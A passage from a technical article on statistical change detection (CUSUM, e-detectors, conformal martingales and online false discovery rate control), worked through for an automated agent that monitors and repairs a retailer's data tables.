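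This trade-off is very favorable for the retailer. Raising the ARL of each table from 10,000 to 1,000,000 cuts false alarms across all 500 tables from one every 20 hours to one about every 12 weeks. The agent then takes about nine hours longer to notice a shift of one standard deviation, and about a day and a half longer to notice a shift of half a standard deviation. Whether the added delay is acceptable depends on how much harm a needless write and an hour of bad data each do, but an operator who has never done this calculation has probably set the threshold too low.

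All of this assumes independent measurements and known distributions before and after the change. Real business data satisfy neither assumption.

### A baseline estimated from data

Mei (2006) notes in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* that most research fixes the false alarm rate under one given no-change distribution. An agent has to estimate that distribution from past data, and the estimate is always slightly off.

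*An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) measures the effect in simulations of short production runs. The target was a mean run length of 30, with runs cut off at the end of production. When the baseline came from only 25 groups of measurements, the actual mean run length ranged from about 24 to 31. The paper recommends using at least 100 groups if the target must be guaranteed.

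The damage from an error of that size grows quickly with the ARL. Suppose the retailer's agent estimates the average of each table from 25 independent readings, which gives a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations. In about one table in six, the estimate is too low by at least that much. An estimate 0.2 standard deviations too low makes healthy readings look high, so the CUSUM score falls by an average of only 0.3 per healthy check instead of 0.5. The ARL grows roughly exponentially with the product of this downward drift and the threshold, so a nominal ARL of 10,000 drops to about 900, according to a standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. About 80 of the 500 tables would have an ARL this low or lower, and those 80 alone would produce more false alarms than the operator had planned for all 500.

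If the estimate is too high by the same amount, the ARL rises to roughly 150,000. The average ARL over all tables therefore rises, even though many tables raise false alarms far too early. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) reports the same pattern in research on control charts. It recommends that any guarantee state how much baseline data it assumes and how often an individual chart will meet it.

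Estimation error also makes the ARL grow by a smaller factor than intended when the operator accepts a longer delay to reduce false alarms. In a table whose estimate is 0.2 standard deviations too low, raising the nominal ARL from 10,000 to 1,000,000 raises the real one from about 900 to about 14,500, a sixteenfold increase rather than a hundredfold one.

More baseline data helps, but even with 100 readings, the same one-in-six bad luck leaves an ARL of about 2,800, still far from 10,000. An operator can also raise the thresholds to allow for the uncertainty. *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) does this for a related chart that tracks changes in variability, and finds that it brings poor false alarm rates under control but slows detection. Very early false alarms still become more likely as the baseline sample shrinks, and the paper also recommends a baseline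 of at least 100 samples.

*CUSUM ARL* (2019) argues that the problem disappears with a self-starting CUSUM, which refines its estimate of the baseline as readings arrive and collects fresh warm-up data after every alarm. Each baseline is then used for only one run, and the errors average out over many runs. This is true of the long-run average, but at an ARL of 10,000 hourly checks a table has less than one false alarm a year, so the averaging takes decades. Collecting fresh warm-up data is also risky for an agent that repairs data, because if its repair failed, the fault will count as normal in the new baseline.

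Gordon and Pollak avoid estimating the average. For normal data with a known standard deviation, their version of Shiryaev–Roberts uses only the differences between readings, which don't depend on the unknown average. At high thresholds, its ARL is nearly the same as if the average were known. The method still assumes that the data are normal and that the standard deviation is correct, and these assumptions may not hold. In the network traffic that Polunchenko and colleagues studied, the variance was proportional to the average, whereas the usual model for such counts requires the two to be equal.

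### Readings that depend on one another

A sale or a slow payment page affects several hours in a row, so neighbouring readings tend to be high or low together, which is called autocorrelation. CUSUM treats each high reading as new evidence, although part of it repeats the hour before. If the correlation between one hour and the next is 0.3 and fades geometrically after that, a rough calculation for a CUSUM with a nominal ARL of 10,000 gives a real ARL of only a few hundred.

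The usual correction is to predict each reading from the previous ones and run CUSUM on the prediction errors, which are close to independent if the prediction model is good. This restores the ARL, but detection is still slower than with independent readings. With a correlation of 0.3, each hourly reading carries only about 54% as much information about a lasting shift as an independent one, so the formula's delay for a shift of one standard deviation at an ARL of 10,000 rises from 18 observations to 34. *Beyond boundaries* describes a 1998 result by the statistician Tze Leung Lai that extends Lorden's lower bound to many kinds of dependent data, so a better detector can't shorten this delay much.

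A baseline that doesn't account for the day of the week causes a similar problem. If the hourly average is one standard deviation higher on Saturdays, CUSUM takes about 15 hours to detect the increase, so it will raise an alarm on most Saturdays.

If the agent keeps a separate baseline for each of the 168 hours of the week, eight weeks of history provide only eight readings per baseline, which makes estimation error a worse problem. Some of these errors cancel as the score accumulates from hour to hour, but the rest recur every week. A model with fewer parameters, such as one daily pattern plus an adjustment for weekends, usually works better with a short history.

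### The wrong size of shift

To use CUSUM, the operator must also guess the size of the shift. For normally distributed data, the score tends to rise after a change only if the real shift is more than half the guessed size. A CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation, with an ARL of 10,000, needs about 73 observations to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, while one designed for that smaller shift needs about 49. To detect a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, the first CUSUM needs about 530.

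Underestimating the size of the shift delays detection much less than overestimating it. A CUSUM designed for a shift of half a standard deviation detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 18 observations, compared with 15 for a CUSUM designed for the larger shift. An operator who doesn't know what faults to expect should therefore design for the smallest shift worth correcting.

Lorden's 1971 paper offers an alternative for many standard families of distributions. At each check, the detector searches over possible shift sizes and change points and uses the combination that fits best. As the ARL grows, its delay approaches log(ARL)/I for whichever shift occurs. The search takes more computation, and Lorden and Pollak later developed versions that need less because they estimate the shift from the preceding observations.

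Yu, Madrid Padilla and colleagues, in *A note on online change point detection*, go further and assume that the averages before and after the change are both unknown. Their detector splits the history at every possible point and compares the averages on either side. It needs a bound on how widely the readings fluctuate, but not their exact distribution. It also needs enough healthy data before the change, because a fault present almost from the start leaves too little for comparison. Smaller shifts require more of this data. Other detectors assume even less about the distribution.

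Because the size of the fluctuations is usually unknown too, Yu and colleagues recommend setting the thresholds by simulation, using data from before any change. For the retailer, that could mean running the detector on a year of healthy data and counting the alarms. One table provides 8,760 hourly checks, in which a detector with an ARL of 10,000 raises less than one false alarm on average, too few to measure that table's false alarm rate. All 500 tables together should produce about 440, which is enough to check the overall rate but not to reliably identify the tables with bad baselines, where the agent would make most of its needless repairs.

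## Evidence that holds without a known distribution: e-values and e-detectors

CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts fail on tables with bad baselines because they treat an estimated distribution as the true one. An operator who can't describe the distribution of healthy data may still be able to state a limit that healthy data should stay within. Suppose the retailer's agent checks every hour whether the orders in a table match the payments received. Late payments occasionally make the check fail, and the operator regards any failure rate up to 1% as healthy, even if the rate differs between day and night. To use this limit, the agent needs a measure of evidence that is valid for all healthy failure rates, however often the agent looks at the data.

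### Repeated looks at a p-value

The usual measure of evidence is the p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if nothing has changed. An agent that acts when the p-value is below 5% has a 5% chance of a false alarm if it tests only once, at a sample size fixed in advance. If it tests after every new observation and acts the first time the p-value falls below 5%, each test adds another chance of a false alarm. For a standard two-sided test on normal data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after 10 tests, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000, and it approaches 100% as testing continues.

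Statisticians have known since at least the 1940s that repeatedly testing data as it arrives, and stopping once a result is significant, inflates false positives. One of them named the problem "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. A monitoring agent that tests its data every hour does the same thing by design.

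### A bet against the limit

An e-value is a nonnegative number, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed. It can be interpreted as the dollar payout when the agent bets $1 that something has changed. If nothing has changed, the average payout is at most $1, so a large payout is evidence of a change.

For the hourly check, let X be 1 if the check fails and 0 if it passes. The ticket pays

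1 + 20(X − 0.01),

which is $0.80 for a pass and $20.80 for a failure. At a failure rate of exactly 1%, the expected payout is 0.99 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 20.80 = $1, and at any lower rate it is less. The agent reinvests everything after each check, so the payouts multiply. Three failures in ten checks turn $1 into 20.8³ × 0.8⁷, or about $1,900.

A running total like this is an e-process, a sequence of nonnegative numbers whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if nothing has changed. The agent's money qualifies because each ticket's expected payout is at most its price, whatever happened before, so no rule for when to quit can make the game profitable on average.

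Ville's inequality, published by Jean Ville in 1939, states that if nothing has changed, the probability that an e-process ever reaches c is at most 1/c. Suppose the agent quits as soon as it holds c dollars, and let p be the probability that this ever happens. Its expected money on quitting is at least p × c dollars but can't exceed $1, so p is at most 1/c. A healthy table therefore has at most a 1-in-1,900 chance of ever producing $1,900, however long the agent checks it.

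That freedom weakens the evidence. If the agent had planned to look only once, after exactly ten checks, the chance of three or more failures at a 1% failure rate would have been about 1 in 8,800, which is much stronger evidence.

A stake of 20 makes the payout equal to the likelihood ratio for a fault with a 20.8% failure rate, so it suits faults of about that size. It makes money in the long run only if the failure rate is above about 6.8%, so the agent would lose money over time against a fault that raises the rate to only 5%. A stake of 4 would be best for that fault. With a stake of 100, the agent would lose everything the first time a check passes.

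### From one bet to an e-detector

A single bet works poorly for monitoring a table over a long period because the agent must win back what it lost while the table was healthy. A CUSUM without its reset has the same problem. After 100 checks of a healthy table, one of which fails, the agent's $1 has shrunk to about five billionths of a dollar. If a fault with a 20.8% failure rate then begins, the agent needs about 60 checks to reach $10,000, compared with 20 for a fresh bet.

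*E-detectors* avoids this by starting a new $1 bet at every check and adding up the value of all the bets. If Lₙ is the payout of the latest ticket, the total is

Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1), starting from M₀ = 0.

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts formula with a payout in place of the likelihood ratio. During a long run of passes, the total settles at 4, since 0.8 × (4 + 1) = 4. The table below starts from a total of 4 and compares it with a single bet placed just before the first failure.

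| Check | Result | Single bet | Sum of all bets (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fail | 20.8 | 104 |
| 2 | pass | 16.6 | 84 |
| 3 | pass | 13.3 | 68 |
| 4 | fail | 277 | 1,435 |
| 5 | pass | 222 | 1,149 |
| 6 | pass | 177 | 920 |
| 7 | pass | 142 | 737 |
| 8 | pass | 113 | 590 |
| 9 | fail | 2,359 | 12,297 |
| 10 | pass | 1,887 | 9,839 |

With a threshold of 10,000, the agent raises an alarm at check 9.

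An e-detector is a nonnegative running total M that satisfies E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ] at every stopping time τ if nothing has changed. The sum of bets meets this condition because the agent has placed τ bets of $1 by the time it stops at check τ, and each has an expected value of at most $1. The agent decides whether to place each bet before seeing that check's result, so it can't choose only the bets that win.

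The guarantee on the average run length takes one more line. Let T be the first check at which M reaches A. If there is a positive chance that this never happens, the ARL is infinite. Otherwise M is at least A at the alarm, so

A ≤ E[M_T] ≤ E[T] = ARL.

This proof requires that the chance of failure at each check, given everything that came before, is at most 1%. The checks can be dependent, the failure rate can vary, and the distribution can be unknown.

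The same argument works when the length of the monitoring period depends on the data. Ramdas shows that the probability of a false alarm by any stopping time σ is at most E[σ]/A. If a migration ends when the tables look settled, and that takes 336 checks on average, the probability of a false alarm before the end is at most 3.4% with A = 10,000. Conversely, every alarm rule that satisfies this bound for all stopping times is the threshold rule of some e-detector, so an operator who wants the bound needs to consider only e-detectors.

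### What the weaker assumption costs

If results after the change are independent and 20.8% of checks fail, *E-detectors* bounds the mean delay at about 30 checks when A = 10,000. If the size of the fault is unknown, the agent can average two e-detectors, with stakes of 20 and 4, because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. At worst, one of them must reach 20,000 by itself for the average to reach 10,000. This adds about two checks at the 20.8% failure rate, and about 17 to the roughly 220 required at a 5% failure rate. Comparing the larger of the two totals with the original threshold would detect faults sooner but void the guarantee.

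The bet also works for any measurement between 0 and 1. In the table with 100 new rows an hour, a fault doubles the share of missing values from 2% to 4%. With a known distribution, the formula log(ARL)/I gives a delay of about 12 hours at an ARL of 10,000. If the agent assumes only that the expected share is at most 2% each hour and bets with a stake of 45, the same calculation gives about 18 hours. The slower detector's guarantee holds even if gaps arrive in batches, as when one supplier's file lacks ten values at once, whereas such batches would invalidate the 12-hour detector's false alarm rate.

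The worked example in *E-detectors* uses the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose points margins varied so much from season to season that no standard distribution fitted them. The detector required only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the average was at most −1 before the change. Its threshold, set without simulation or historical data, gave an ARL of at least 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons. It detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, the team's first after LeBron James returned.

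### Betting on the order of the data

Sometimes the operator can't state a limit either. The agent can then test whether the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent observations are exchangeable if their distribution doesn't change. A change point breaks exchangeability because the unusual values gather at the end.

Conformal test martingales test exchangeability by betting against it. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) dates the first attempt to detect changes with them to 2005. The agent gives each observation a score, such as the error of a prediction model, and calculates the share of all scores so far that are lower, breaking ties at random. Under exchangeability, these shares (conformal p-values) are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the data. The agent bets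 that they aren't. If recent observations keep ranking near the top, a bet on high ranks accumulates winnings, and Ville's inequality limits how often that happens by chance.

*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) proposes using these bets to decide when a prediction model needs retraining, which is a write action. The paper's experiments trained models to predict the quality of white wine, then ran them on more white wines followed by red ones. The alarm threshold was 100, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1%. The median delay was 55 red wines when the score was the error of a small neural network, and 29 when it was the distance to the most similar wine in the training data. A poor score can make detection much slower. With the absolute error of a support vector model, the median delay was 720 wines, and at least a quarter of the runs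 raised no alarm within 1,000.

These bets lose money on healthy data too. In a simulation of a million healthy observations, the median capital fell to 10⁻¹⁷²⁰ of its starting value. Vovk and colleagues therefore use the simple threshold of 100 early on and add conformal versions of CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts for later changes. They offer two schedules:

- In the variable schedule, the operator picks a target lifespan for the model, such as a million observations, and retrains when the evidence reaches a matching threshold. The mean time to a false alarm in simulations was about 1.1 million observations, but a quarter of the runs ended before 320,000.
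- In the fixed schedule, the operator sets the retraining date in advance and brings it forward only on strong evidence. The chance of retraining early for no reason is at most 3%.

The fixed schedule looks better for an agent because people can plan for the retraining and check it. In both cases, the alarm is raised only when two of three bets agree, each based on a model trained on a different part of the data.

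Ramdas and colleagues explain that no bet against exchangeability can make money if the gambler sees the raw data and the bet must be fair under every exchangeable distribution. Conformal bets avoid this limit by using only the ranks. The guarantee therefore covers alarms based on the ranks, but not an agent that reads the raw rows of the table it monitors and uses them to choose when to stop.

### Detectors for unknown baselines

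Conformal methods had a reliable false alarm guarantee long before anyone knew how quickly they detect changes. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* shows that the standard versions can be very slow. When they limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, the detection delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. When they control the ARL instead, the delay can grow with the square root of the ARL rather than its logarithm.

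The version that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm places a single bet at the first check, so after a change it must win back its earlier losses before it can raise an alarm. The versions that limit the ARL cancel those losses by dividing the money at the current check by the money at an earlier one. But if the agent has spread its money over small and large bets, the large ones lose nearly all of theirs during a long healthy period, and the division doesn't restore their share. The new method gives every restart fresh money, spread across all the bets. In a simulation with a shift of 1.2 standard deviations and a 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, it cut the median delay by a factor of about 350 for the latest change tested. With scores learned from the data, its delay approaches log(ARL)/I for late changes, without being given the old distribution or the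 new one. It assumes independent observations.

In Saha and Ramdas's method, the operator specifies a broad family of distributions but not which members apply before and after the change. The agent keeps an e-detector for every possible baseline and raises an alarm only when all of them have reached A. Since one of these baselines is the true one, and its e-detector takes at least A checks on average to reach A, the ARL is at least A.

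In a simulation with a shift of one standard deviation after 500 healthy readings, A = 1,000 and the size of the fluctuations known, the mean delay was 17.3 observations, compared with 28.5 for an earlier method based on repeated confidence intervals. CUSUM needs about 10 at that ARL when given both averages, so having neither adds about seven observations to the delay. The method also needs more computation at each check as the history grows.

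Neither method can reliably detect a change that comes soon after monitoring starts. Saha and Ramdas prove that if a detector's chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 0.01%, and the average shifts by one standard deviation after only five readings, its chance of ever detecting the shift is at most 35%. An agent that starts watching a new table shortly before an import job breaks will probably accept the broken data as normal, however long it keeps watching.

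Ramdas has also worked out which changes are detectable when observations are independent and follow one distribution before the change and another after it. They are detectable exactly when there is a finite or countably infinite list of tests, each using a fixed number of observations, such that every faulty distribution sets off at least one test more often than any healthy distribution does. If such a list exists, one e-detector can detect every faulty distribution with a delay that grows only with the logarithm of the ARL. If not, then for any family of detectors with a limit on early false alarms, there is some faulty distribution for which the worst-case delay is always at least half the required ARL.

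An agent can detect some faults only by comparing several observations. Suppose every row of a column should hold the same currency code, but the agent doesn't know which. It can't detect a fault from one row, since any code could be the right one, but two rows with different codes are enough because a healthy column never contains them.

### Cycles, trends and dependence

Ordinary business data violate some of the assumptions behind these guarantees, for example when failure rates follow a daily cycle. Suppose the payment check fails 2% of the time for six hours each night and about 0.7% of the time otherwise, which averages 1%. The nightly rate breaks the assumption because a ticket bought at night has an expected payout of $1.20. Over six hours, the expected value of a bet grows to about $3, so the guaranteed ARL falls from 10,000 to about 3,300.

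The agent can fix this by using a limit of 2% at night and 0.7% by day. The payout rule may change from check to check as long as the agent sets it before seeing the result. A single limit of 2% would also be valid, but it would make daytime faults harder to detect.

Conformal bets work less well with cycles, because the order of hourly data carries information even when nothing is wrong. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new observations in randomly shuffled batches. Shuffling each day's observations as one batch would hide most of a daily cycle, but the agent would then have to wait for each day to end.

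The bet against a limit works better when there is a slow, harmless trend. If the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 0.9% over a year because more customers choose a slow payment method, the guarantee for this bet still holds. A conformal bet may eventually raise an alarm, because later observations rank differently from earlier ones, and so may a detector that assumes a constant but unknown baseline. The drawback of using a limit is that the bet also misses a fault that suddenly raises the rate from 0.3% to 0.9%.

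Dependence between checks shortens the ARL the most. Suppose the check still fails 1% of the time overall, but after a failure the next check fails 30% of the time, because a late payment file often stays late. Three failures in a row, which push the e-detector past 10,000, now happen far more often. A rough calculation gives an ARL of about 1,300. The bet requires a failure rate of at most 1% given the past, though not independence, and the rate after a failure is 30%. Applying a limit of 30% to any check that follows a failure, and 1% to the rest, restores the guarantee.

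Saha and Ramdas have a version of their detector for operators who don't know these two rates. It assumes that each result depends only on the one before, and it compares the observed transitions between passes and failures with every possible pair of constant rates. If a fault raises the failure rate after a pass from 0.7% to 10%, the leading term of their formula gives a delay of about 60 checks at an ARL of 10,000, and the real delay would be longer. The guarantee fails if results also depend on earlier checks, for instance if a payment file that is late on Monday tends to be late again on Tuesday.

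## Watching many data streams at once

An e-detector with a threshold of 10,000 guarantees an ARL of at least 10,000 checks for a single table. That guarantee doesn't limit how many of the retailer's 500 tables the agent wrongly declares broken, or what share of a batch of repairs is unnecessary. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem and have several ways of counting the errors.

### Three measures of error

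Suppose the agent declares that R tables have changed, and V of those declarations are false.

- The family-wise error rate is P(V ≥ 1), the probability of at least one false declaration.
- The per-family error rate is E[V], the expected number of false declarations.
- The false discovery rate (FDR) is E[V / max(R, 1)], the expected share of declarations that are false. If the agent declares nothing, the share counts as zero.

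Suppose the agent tests each of the 500 tables once, with a 1% chance of a false declaration per healthy table. If nothing has changed, it makes five false declarations on average. If the tables are also independent, the probability of at least one false declaration is 99.3%. The FDR is the same, because every declaration is false. If 45 tables are broken and the agent finds them all, it still makes about 4.6 false declarations on average among the 455 healthy tables, but the FDR drops to about 9%.

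The FDR is never larger than the family-wise error rate, which is never larger than the expected number of false alarms. A limit on the FDR suits quarantines, because a person who reviews 50 of them can tolerate a few needless ones. It suits deletions badly, because deleting a healthy table does the same harm however many other deletions were correct.

### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

The oldest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error limit by the number of tests. With ten tables and a 5% limit, the agent declares a change in a table only if that table's p-value is at most 0.5%. This keeps the expected number of false declarations at or below 0.05, regardless of how the tables depend on one another.

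The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, limits the FDR instead. The agent sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 0.5%. It then flags the k tables with the smallest p-values.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
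| 4 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 9% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| 7–10 | 21% to 88% | 0.5% | 3.5% to 5.0% |

The agent flags two tables with Bonferroni and five with Benjamini–Hochberg. With Benjamini–Hochberg, it flags the third table even though that table doesn't meet its own limit, because the fifth table meets its limit.

*Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) explains the procedure as an estimate of the share of declarations that are false. With a cutoff of 2.4%, ten healthy tables would produce an average of 0.24 false declarations. Dividing by the five declarations gives 4.8%, which is within the limit. A cutoff of 9% would give 0.9 expected false declarations out of six, or 15%. The guarantee holds if the p-values are independent or satisfy a specific technical form of positive dependence.

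### Tests that arrive without end

Benjamini–Hochberg needs all the p-values at once, and Bonferroni needs the number of tests in advance. Suppose the retailer's agent also checks each supplier's file on arrival, and must accept or quarantine it before the next one comes. It could set each file's share of the 5% in advance, but as files kept arriving, the shares would shrink towards zero, along with the chance of catching a bad file.

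Alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine proposed in 2008, treats the error limit as a budget. Each test uses up some of the budget, and each declaration restores some. A declaration does this because it increases the total number of declarations, so the agent can make more false ones later without raising the false share above the limit. *SAFFRON* (2018) notes that the original version controls only a modified FDR, the expected number of false declarations divided by the expected number of all declarations. A later rule, LORD++, controls the FDR itself when the p-values are independent.

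Suppose an agent runs LORD++ with a 5% limit and a starting budget of 2.5%. The first declaration adds 2.5% to the budget, and each later one adds 5%. The first adds less because the denominator of the FDR is 1 whether there are zero declarations or one. The agent divides the starting budget and each addition among the tests that follow, using 1/2 on the next test, 1/6 on the one after, then 1/12, and in general 1/(n(n + 1)) on the n-th.

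| File | p-value | Limit | Decision | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1.25% | accept | 1.25% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.42% | quarantine | 3.33% |
| 3 | 4% | 1.46% | accept | 1.88% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.54% | quarantine | 6.33% |
| 5 | 2% | 2.79% | quarantine | 8.54% |
| 6 | 60% | 3.52% | accept | 5.02% |

The limit for file 3 is a twelfth of the starting budget plus half of what file 2 earned. File 5, with a p-value of 2%, would have passed as healthy in any earlier position. The six limits add up to about 10%, and dividing that sum by the three declarations gives an estimated 3.3% share of false declarations.

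If the agent accepts every later file, the limit for file 105 is 0.0014%, about one in 70,000. Statisticians call this decline in the limit alpha-death. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) points out that it affects most anomaly detection, because real anomalies are rare. Practical schedules lower the limit more slowly, which delays the problem. Another remedy is to measure the false share with a decaying memory, so that old declarations count for less.

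SAFFRON, a relative of LORD++, uses none of its error budget on tests with p-values below a threshold (50% by default), so the budget lasts longer when many files are bad. In simulations by Robertson and colleagues, SAFFRON found more real effects than LORD++ when more than about 5% of the tests had a real effect. Running every test at the 5% level with no correction gave an FDR as high as 65% when only 1% of the tests had a real effect.

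Files from one supplier tend to fail together, which violates the assumption that tests are independent. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (2021) extends the guarantee to one kind of positive dependence between nearby tests. In *e-GAI*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) replace the p-values with e-values that need only be valid given the earlier decisions. In e-LORD, their version of LORD, the agent declares a change when the e-value reaches 1 divided by the current limit.

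In e-LORD, each declaration reduces how much of the error budget later tests use. After R declarations, a test with limit a uses a/(R + 1), and the total used can never exceed the FDR limit. Declarations don't add to the budget. Zhang and colleagues reason that adding to it would be dangerous when the evidence is strongly correlated, because one false declaration makes the next more likely.

One test used half-hourly counts of New York taxi passengers, which include five known disruptions such as a snowstorm, and set the FDR limit at 10%. e-LORD made 47 discoveries, of which 8.5% lay outside the periods marked as disruptions. e-LOND, an older e-value rule that is valid under any dependence, made 33 discoveries, of which 6.1% lay outside those periods.

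### Stopping at the first false alarm

An agent that watches 500 tables retests each one every hour, and the data determine when it acts. In *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026) prove that the two standard guarantees conflict in this setting, because any procedure with a finite average run length (ARL) has a worst-case false discovery rate (FDR) of one.

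The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose no table ever changes. The ARL is then the expected time until the agent first declares a change in any table.
2. If that expected time is finite, the first declaration comes sooner or later with probability 1.
3. Let the user stop at that moment, which is a valid stopping time.
4. Nothing has changed, so every declaration in the report is false. The false share is always 1, and so is its expected value.

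A longer average run length (ARL) doesn't help, because even if the first false alarm takes 10,000 hours on average, the report made at that alarm is still entirely false. By the same argument, the family-wise error rate is also one.

Limiting the FDR at each fixed time does not stop false declarations from accumulating over many checks. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested such a method, published by Gandy and Lau in 2013, on 100 simulated streams with a 5% limit. When nothing changed, the chance of a false declaration was about 5% at each of checks 100, 200 and 400. But by check 400 the method had made at least one false declaration in 91% of runs, and an agent that acts on the first declaration would have acted wrongly in all of those.

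Deciding at a fixed hour, such as 2 a.m. every night, doesn't solve this either. In the FDR, a night with no declarations counts as a false share of zero. In a healthy system, a 5% limit therefore allows about 18 nights a year with false declarations, and those are the only nights when the agent writes anything.

The theorem concerns the worst case, in which nothing ever breaks. If faults are common, the first alarm may well be true. But an operator who wants a guarantee that holds however often tables break can't have both a finite ARL and a low FDR at every stopping time.

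### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose to let the permitted error grow with the time spent watching. Their measure, error over patience (EOP), is the largest value of

FDR at τ / E[τ]

over all possible change points and all stopping times τ with a finite expected value. If the EOP is at most α, the FDR is at most α × B for any stopping rule that lasts B checks or fewer on average. To keep the FDR within 5% over a 30-day period of 720 hourly checks, the retailer sets α = 0.05/720, or 1 in 14,400.

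The procedure that achieves this, e-d-BH, is a Benjamini–Hochberg rule for e-detectors. The agent keeps one e-detector for each of the K tables. At every check it sorts them from largest to smallest, finds the largest r for which the r-th value is at least

K / (α × r),

and declares those r tables. With 500 tables, a single broken table needs an e-detector of 7.2 million. If ten tables break together, each needs only 720,000.

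This works because each of the N tables the agent declares has an e-detector of at least K/(αN), so 1/N is at most α/K times that e-detector. Each false declaration adds 1/N to the false share, so the false share is at most α/K times the sum of the e-detectors of all unchanged tables. Each of these e-detectors has an expected value of at most E[τ], and there are at most K of them, so the FDR is at most α × E[τ].

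This also guarantees an ARL of at least 1/α for the whole system. For the retailer, that is 14,400 hours, or 600 days, compared with 20 hours when each table has its own monitor with an ARL of 10,000 hours. By the formula log(threshold)/I, raising the threshold from 10,000 to 7.2 million delays detection of a one-standard-deviation shift in a single table by about 13 hours. If ten tables shift together, the added delay is about nine hours.

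The guarantee still holds after some tables have really changed. Suppose the agent waits until it can declare changes in five tables, and at most two ever change. At least three of the five declarations are then false, so the FDR is at least 3/5. Since the FDR is also at most α × E[τ], the expected wait, E[τ], must be at least 3/(5α). With the retailer's α, that is 8,640 hours, or 360 days.

The expected wait for the first false declaration can be shorter, because true declarations lower the threshold for the other tables. If at most two tables change, the expected wait is guaranteed to be at least 1/(3α), or 200 days instead of 600. An operator who cares about the number of false writes can use e-d-Bonferroni, which keeps the threshold at K/α for every table. It guarantees an expected wait of at least 1/α, however many tables have changed.

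Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 streams with a horizon of 400 checks and a 5% limit. The changed streams shifted by half a standard deviation, and the simulation measured how long each rule took to find 80% of them.

| Rule | False alarm within 400 checks, no change | Delay, 10 streams changed | Delay, 50 streams changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 3% | 85 | 77 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 3% | 104 | 112 |
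| Separate Shiryaev–Roberts monitors, threshold 8,000 | 97% | 61 | 68 |

With 50 changed streams, e-d-BH gives up about nine checks to bring the chance of a false alarm down from 97% to 3%.

All of these guarantees cover one report at one stopping time. An agent that repairs a table and restarts its monitor makes a series of reports, and Dandapanthula and Ramdas leave the errors that accumulate over such a series as an open problem. Until someone solves it, the operator can stay within what the proof covers by setting B to the whole period between human reviews and letting the agent report only once in that period, although this is restrictive.

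### Limits at fixed times or on average

Other methods control the FDR of many streams without dividing by patience, and each needs a different assumption.

*Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025) presents SHEREF, a method that limits the FDR at every fixed time. SHEREF divides each Shiryaev–Roberts score by the number of checks so far, which turns it into an e-value, and then applies the e-value form of Benjamini–Hochberg. Streams may depend on one another, and the operator can add or remove them, which suits a retailer that adds and drops tables. The method assumes that the agent has the correct distribution of each reading, given the past, both before and after a change. The operator must also cap the number of active streams in advance.

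In the simulation above, SHEREF found 80% of 50 changes in 68 checks, sooner than e-d-BH. It raised a false alarm in 6% of runs without a change, close to the 5% limit even though its guarantee doesn't cover stopping at the first alarm. Its drawback is a threshold that rises in proportion to time. For the retailer, this threshold would equal the e-d-BH threshold at 720 checks and be about 14 times as high at 10,000.

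Gandy and Lau's method assumes independent streams and a known no-change distribution. Dividing its limit by the horizon makes it safe at any stopping time up to that horizon. With 50 changed streams, this adjusted version first reported a change 38 or 39 checks after it happened, compared with about 29 for e-d-BH.

Bayesian methods assume that the operator knows how probable a change is at each time. They limit the FDR on average over that prior distribution, which is a weaker guarantee than a limit for every possible set of change points. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested two of them with a prior in which half of the streams change, after 100 checks on average. When the simulated changes followed this prior, one method reported much sooner than e-d-BH and kept the average FDR under 5%. When nothing changed, the same method made a false first report in 95% of runs. The other Bayesian method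 did so in only 3%. A wrong prior therefore doesn't always lead to many false reports, but the guarantee doesn't hold when the prior is wrong.

Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, explain why few methods are designed to give the strongest guarantee. If declarations are permanent and the FDR must stay below α for every set of change points, the chance of ever raising a false alarm in a healthy system must also stay below α. Late changes then take a long time to detect, as with a single stream. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show how to build such a rule by replacing the e-detectors with e-processes. With the weights they suggest, a one-standard-deviation shift that begins at check 10,000 takes about 37 more observations to detect than under e-d-BH at the same α. For permanent deletion, an extra wait of a day and a half may be acceptable.

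### One fault, many alarms

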